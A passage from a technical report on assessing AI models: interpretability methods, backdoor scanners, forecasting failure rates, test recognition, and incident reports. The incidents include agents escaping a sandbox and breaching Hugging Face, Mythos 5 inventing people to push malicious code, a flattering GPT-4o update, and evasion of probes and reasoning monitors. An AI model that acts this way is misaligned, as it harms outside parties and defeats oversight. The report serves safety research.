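Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, and no feature strength can be negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that the features that remain in use despite the second penalty each have a single meaning.

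In May 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and many had recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or security flaws in code. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but it shows less about what the feature does at normal strengths.

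Autoencoders also lose information. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation, so the features an assessor reads describe a noticeably worse model than GPT-4.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features help with a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, and published negative results in March 2025. An ordinary probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. No single autoencoder feature was good enough. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed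 only about half the gap. A probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority.

This is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something an assessor can already define, but weaker evidence about using them to find problems nobody has thought to label.

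### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is an attempt to recover the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute that computes with sparse features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these features increased or reduced one another, and removed the weak links.

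In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

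The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the replacement ran alone, its most probable token matched the original model's only about half the time, so the graphs include correction terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention proportions as given, so it doesn't explain why a position drew on one earlier word and ignored another. At the time, a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. An assessor could use the method to investigate one alarming answer, but not to check millions of answers.

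### Asking the model

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than inspecting its internals, but its explanation can be wrong. In the circuit-tracing work, Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

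Researchers can intervene on a model's activations to test which internal representations it can put into words, a question that Gurnee and colleagues also studied in July 2026. In October 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic added the direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that models can report on their internal state, but the reports are far too unreliable for an assessor to be reassured when a model reports nothing.

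### Blind audits

All these methods appear to work better when the researchers know what they should find. In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour and another has to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the automatic judges used in reinforcement learning, including by exploiting made-up biases in those judges, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this.

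Three of the four teams had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts, and it failed. This is consistent with the idea that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team failed by chance, it would be the team without access one time in four. The successful teams could also search the training data for suspicious documents, so we can't tell from their success how much the parameters alone helped.

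Anthropic later gave the same model to an automated investigator, which found the objective in 13 per cent of single attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many attempts.

*AuditBench* (2026) made larger comparisons possible with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator tested on these models did best with tools that only send prompts, especially those that use other models to generate many varied prompts. Some tools for reading internals produced useful evidence on their own, but the investigator used it poorly. Access to the parameters therefore helps only an auditor who can interpret the resulting evidence.

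The UK AI Security Institute set a harder task in 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. The second team could not reliably identify them, even with methods that read the models' internals. Briefly training a suspect model on a correct answer restored its hidden ability, but this sometimes also improved the models that were not deliberately doing badly, which made the results hard to interpret.

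### Backdoor scanners

A scanner is a program that examines a network and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. In TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, NIST ran competing scanners on hidden collections of clean and tampered models. Some scanners look for statistical traces in the weights. Others use trigger inversion, which searches for a short input that forces many different examples into one class.

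Scanners work fairly well on classifiers. Piccolo, a scanner that Liu and colleagues published in 2022, was more than 90 per cent accurate on 3,839 text models from TrojAI and earlier research. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so a scanner can try to force each one. This is harder with a chatbot, because it can write almost anything and the attacker's target text is unknown.

Knowing the output a trigger produces may not be enough to find the trigger. In a 2023 competition on language models, participants received the target outputs and had to recover the planted triggers. They found many strings that produced the outputs, but the best entries recovered only about 16 per cent of the planted triggers, roughly the same as a simple baseline of random guesses. The other strings worked like adversarial examples, and nothing distinguished the planted triggers from them.

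Microsoft researchers reported better results in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They observed that models often memorise poisoned training examples and can be prompted to repeat them, and that a trigger causes unusual attention patterns. Their scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models trained to produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. The detection rate also applies only to attackers who haven't adapted their triggers to the scanner.

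### A formula for when answers turn bad

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, George Washington University physicists Johnson and Huo (2026) claim that a formula can predict from a model's internal vectors when its answers will turn from good to bad. They released a preprint in February, and the journal *Patterns* published the paper in October.

They choose six phrases for good answers and six for bad ones, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". The average internal vector of the good phrases is B, and that of the bad ones is D. Each earlier piece P of the conversation has its own vector. With a scaling constant set to 1, the number of good answers before the first bad one is

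n* = Σ (P·B − P·D)·e^(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B)·e^(B·B)]

rounded up, or zero if the result is negative. The formula applies when B·D is larger than B·B. Each good answer then pulls the model slightly towards the bad ones.

In a made-up example from the preprint, B is (0.8, 0), D is (0.9, 0.5), and the conversation consists of a question at (0.4, −0.3), two other remarks, and the question again. If the remarks are at (0.2, 0.2), which is towards D, the top of the fraction is 0.02 and the bottom is 0.15, so the model gives one good answer before a bad one. If the remarks are at (−0.2, −0.2), the top is 0.51 and the model gives four good answers first. The earlier parts of a conversation therefore affect when the answers turn bad. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave acceptable or alarming answers to the same questions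 depending on their order.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases, while Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives 19 of 21. Both figures appear in a second preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, from May. Johnson and Huo put three questions to each of seven models, and the formula was right in 19 of the 21 cases. Leaving out two cases near the boundary, one of them a miss, gives 18 of 19. To count as correct, a prediction only had to distinguish an immediate shift to undesirable behavior from a delayed one.

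This result is weaker than it sounds. In the February version, with six models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13. If the cases were independent, a forecaster with an average success rate of 13 in 18 would get at least 16 right by luck about 9 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the same three questions recur in related models, so the cases aren't independent.

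Johnson and Huo also used a broad definition of a bad answer. They checked the generated sentences separately and counted harmful, off-topic and garbled text as bad. Small models from before 2023 produce a lot of off-topic and garbled text. The vectors also misjudged negated sentences such as "The Earth is not flat", which share most of their words with the bad phrases.

Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the formula reduces a huge system to one tiny component, "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He also objected that the formula cannot represent safety training, the models tested were old and basic, and the evidence was weak. Johnson replied that frontier systems have the same mechanical design and that the tests included models with billions of parameters.

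The May preprint partly answers the objection about the single component. In a simulation, Johnson and Huo added the other parts of a transformer layer, and the turn came after about five steps instead of four. But they simulated only one layer with random weights, while a trained model has dozens of layers with learned weights. The objection about safety training still stands. Johnson and Huo didn't score the formula on ChatGPT or Claude because those models' parameters are closed, but many safety-trained models have open weights.

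The difference D − B is the same kind of direction that a simple probe uses, so a monitor based on it could well be useful. Like any probe, it would detect only the kinds of bad answer that somebody had listed beforehand.

### When an inspection finds nothing

Inspection can show that a test result is misleading. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Researchers suppressed the internal features associated with being tested, and misaligned behaviour became somewhat more frequent. The ordinary tests had therefore slightly underestimated the model's misaligned behaviour, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. Inspection can also help assessors choose what to test next. If an unexpected feature is active during a routine task, they can write prompts that should activate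 it more strongly.

An inspection that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The feature that matters may be in the part of the activations that an autoencoder discards, or the prompt may be among the three-quarters for which circuit tracing gave little insight. An opponent can also hide the feature. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues optimised harmful prompts to fool probes as well as the model. The share of prompts that a probe caught fell from 100 per cent to zero, while the prompts still got harmful answers 90 per cent of the time. There are also proofs that no efficient inspection can find some kinds of backdoor.

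An assessor can learn more from an inspection that finds nothing by measuring how often the inspectors succeed. Someone outside the inspection team plants known behaviours in several copies of the model and mixes these with untouched copies. If the team finds nine of ten planted behaviours and raises few false alarms, its failure to find anything in the real model is some evidence that nothing similar is there. It is little evidence that the model is free of behaviours unlike the planted ones, or of behaviours hidden by a supplier who knows the team's methods.

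## Forecasting behaviour from smaller models and limited tests

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and how often it will fail before they release it. They estimate the first by extrapolating from small models to a large one, and the second by extrapolating from thousands of tests to millions of uses.

### The scaling law for average loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that predicts the result of a larger run. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, credit the most widely used form to a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

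L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss per token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict with certainty how a text continues. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. Developers estimate E and the positive constants A, B, α and β from small runs.

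Suppose E is 1.7, A and B are 400, and α and β are 0.3. A tenfold increase in parameters then halves the second term, and a tenfold increase in data halves the third. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of 1.7 + 0.80 + 0.32 = 2.82. With ten times as much of both, the loss is 2.26, and with a hundred times as much, it is 1.98. If only the number of parameters grows, the loss can't fall below 2.02.

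The average loss is predictable partly because it covers millions of tokens on many subjects. A model may suddenly get better at predicting one kind of token, such as the last digit of a sum, but different improvements happen at different model sizes, so the average changes smoothly. Averaging doesn't explain why the curve has its particular form. The scaling law is an observed regularity, and its constants apply only to the data and training recipe used to fit them.

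### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent. If an ability really appears this suddenly, researchers cannot predict it from tests on small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such a jump can come from how researchers score the task. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets 0.1 per cent of answers right. At 80 per cent per token the score is 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 60 per cent. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

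*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that using a different measure sometimes removes a sudden jump in measured ability, but that later research found abilities that still appear suddenly. An assessor may also need a score that counts only complete success. For example, a ten-step break-in works only if every step does, so steady progress on individual steps can produce a sudden rise in successful attacks.

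### Forecasting benchmark scores

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether accuracy followed a simple curve as the loss fell. It did on 18 (39 per cent). On each of the others, accuracy either fell, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small choices also changed the results. On one question-answering test, the choice between two training datasets depended on whether researchers measured loss on web text or program code. On another test, accuracy followed a clean curve in one study but not in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some trends may have been missing because the studies covered a narrow range of models. One task showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range of losses.

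A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3 and Q is 50 per cent, ten times as much computation raises Q to 71 per cent, and a hundred times raises it to 84 per cent.

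The team fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a second comparison, the average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 to 4.7 for the older method, which predicts a loss first and then converts it to accuracy.

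These results don't contradict the 39 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and left out results close to chance when fitting the formula. They state that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of computation that differs between tasks, and that the training data matter. Models trained only on a collection of web text stayed at chance on code and mathematics. They didn't test fine-tuned models or models with alternative experts, such as the largest K2-Horizon model.

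Hu and colleagues forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20 per cent, without assuming any formula. They trained a small neural network on records from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network receives a new model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped (logistic) curves that convert loss into accuracy. The logistic method had the advantage of using the true future loss.

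The forecasting network also worked on other model families with up to 12 billion parameters. But it can't replace forecasts from smaller models, because a developer has to start training the large model before using the network. It covers only classification tasks. In 76.6 per cent of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better.

Average loss is especially unhelpful for comparing models built in different ways. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' rankings on six hard tests, where 1 is perfect agreement. A score based on how well each model predicted the tokens of worked solutions had a correlation of 0.81. In a separate experiment, similar measures roughly halved the error of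 accuracy forecasts over an 18-fold increase in computation.

Fine-tuning changes scores too. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of fine-tuned models to estimate the accuracy that only the best 2 per cent exceed for a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, this level barely changed from one period to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, so an estimate of how well others could make an open-weight model perform may soon be too low. The team tested newer models only within the range of computation already covered, so the results don't show what happens with much larger models.

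An accuracy forecast can help an assessor plan. For example, if a future model will probably be good at writing exploits, the developer can prepare stronger safeguards. But the forecast is little help in predicting how often the model will fail in ways that matter for security. A forecast that is off by 2 percentage points is off by 20,000 answers in a million, and even a single leaked password may be unacceptable. Accuracy benchmarks also don't measure whether a model will refuse to help a criminal with a task it can do. Copies of a model trained with different random seeds can get nearly identical scores and still behave differently outside the benchmark.

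### What a clean test can rule out

An assessor can estimate a failure rate by testing the finished model many times. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

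| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real number of failures could be much lower, or even zero. The bound only shows what the tests haven't ruled out.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 73 per cent chance of completing a 313-prompt set without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts.

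The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If an assessor makes 10,000 prompts by filling names into 50 templates, the evidence may be worth little more than 50 tests.
- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and nobody changes the system after testing.
- The assessor notices every failure. If an automatic grader catches only 80 per cent of them, the bound for 10,000 tests rises from 300 to 375 per million.

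Published results often don't show whether these assumptions hold. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reports of zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Google report on Gemini, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the difficulty of the task. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula. A reported rate of 0 per cent without the number of tests is even less informative, since it may have been rounded.

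The assumption about the inputs fails when an attacker chooses them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the measured rate by the number of queries, which doesn't account for attackers who adapt. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal a customer's data. Ordinary users will hardly ever type it, but an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times and succeed every time. A bound on the average failure rate therefore doesn't limit the attacker's success rate, and testers have to search for such prompts deliberately.

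### Extrapolating from near misses

Tests without failures can still differ in how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they calculate the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful output, which can be far too small to observe by sampling. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, log S often follows a straight line at the top of the range:

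log S = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest query in a much larger set. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with that factor of ten, and if the line is straight it halves again with each further one, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. From a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answers, we would therefore predict that a set of 100,000 will include a query that produces one a tenth of the time.

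Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

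These conditions were favourable for forecasting. For each substance, a model wrote all the queries from one instruction, and the test and deployment queries came from the same pool. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the target model's answers.

Forecasts did worse in a later test on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

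They identify two assumptions that can fail: that the scores stay on a straight line beyond the test range, and that the test contains the riskiest kind of input. In one of their constructed examples, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts cannot predict the score of an attack that works differently.

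Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. This cut the forecast's squared error to about a third on the toxic messages. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harmful words to later in its reply.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes rare outputs more common instead of extrapolating. It steers a model towards harmful answers, samples from it, and corrects for the steering. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce an answer, each sample of that answer counts as a thousandth. This can reveal that a prompt occasionally gets a harmful answer, but the assessor still has to choose the right prompts.

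### Models that recognise tests

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can distinguish the two may behave differently in each, even without a plan to deceive. For example, training may have taught it to answer exam-like questions more carefully.

In the worst case, a model never fails in a test it recognises, so only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence, and adding more of the recognisable type hardly helps. If a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 99 per cent of them, the remaining 100 give an upper bound of 3 per cent on its failure rate. That allows up to 30,000 failures in a million uses, compared with 300 if all 10,000 tests counted.

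Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

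The result shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but doesn't show that it behaves differently in them. Anthropic suppressed test-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found more direct evidence of a modest effect on behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building tests from real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. After the new model's release, the team compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

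Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were usually better for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half.

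Outside assessors don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones, such as WildChat. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Neither source helps much with very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Old conversations also lack the attacks that people will design for the new model.

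## Case reports from systems in use

Case reports describe failures in deployed systems that tests and forecasts missed. These failures often happen under conditions that no tester thought to create. Finding the cause is harder than in an experiment, because a deployed system combines trained networks with written software and human decisions, and investigators can't rerun the event with only one of them changed.

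### Failures without an attacker

In October 2025, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles the fleet had driven. The Austin school district then reported that Waymo taxis had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those incidents happened in November, after Waymo had released an update meant to fix the problem. In December, Waymo issued a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

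This could be brittle generalisation, in which a network handles most stopped vehicles well but misreads a bus at an unusual angle. The cause could also be more ordinary. Waymo said the car in Atlanta couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign from its position. Programmers may have written a rule that let the cars move off too early. Waymo hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

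The clinical case is a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's figures implied that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a figure of 63 per cent after checking 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

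Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. A badly chosen threshold could explain the missed patients, but not the 63 per cent, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Part of the gap may come from a different definition of sepsis. The model may also have relied on a shortcut, as the kidney-injury networks could by learning from doctors' orders. A 2024 study, also from Michigan, found that the model did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, much simpler than a neural network, so this kind of failure doesn't require a large or opaque model.

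OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 shows how a change in training can make a working model worse. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. It believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

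This points to data sensitivity, since a new source of feedback changed the model's manner across many subjects. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The release process also failed in an ordinary way. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because its other tests and a user trial looked good.

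### Attacks on deployed systems

In June 2025, Microsoft and the security company Aim Security disclosed a prompt-injection vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak internal information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

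The model's weakness in this case was the one behind all prompt injection. The surrounding software had an ordinary fault, which was that it gave the same assistant confidential files and text from strangers, along with a way to send data out.

Confirmed cases of data poisoning outside research mostly involve filters that keep learning from their users. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. The evidence is less clear for language models. In March 2025, the rating company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. The claims may have entered the training data, but chatbots that search the web could also have found them while answering.

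Attackers also alter inputs to get past detectors, though rarely with the gradient methods that researchers use. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had fooled a commercial detector and found mostly simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos. These tricks still exploit a network's sensitivity to changes that people overlook, but a detector trained on too few kinds of page would also fail on them.

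Gradient-based attacks may therefore be rare outside research. The lack of confirmed backdoors in commercial language models is much weaker evidence that they are rare, because a victim may take a backdoor's output for an ordinary mistake. Backdoors could be fairly common and still go undetected.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

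The most detailed public summary is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. By 19 July they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

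OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents continued their intrusion after finding the correct answer to their task, because the public version of the test also checks how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra intrusion could not have raised their scores.

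OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of other agents' goals. It found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced the probing. But some agents called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

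The case also involved ordinary faults. The supposedly isolated environment could reach a software-download service that had internet access. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

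OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' systems have. In a test built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

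### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
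|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

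To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

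Anthropic replayed the most serious run from chosen points. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one such point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. When researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people, its rate fell to 13 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic's explanation is that the model became convinced its plan was sound by reading its own progress notes.

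These replays are stronger evidence than the original runs that the behaviour depends on the model, because each model continued from the same situation. They also show that a warning may work if given before an attack but fail if given a few steps later. A safety test that gives the warning only at the start could make the model look easier to stop than it is.

Newer Anthropic models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the drop comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

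### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had already disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. According to the exercises' instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

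In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and regretted relying on the models' stated beliefs. In one incident, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. In replays, making the evidence clearer barely changed what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

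Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. An assessor who relies on a model's explanations should therefore also check its actions against an independent record of what it was allowed to access.

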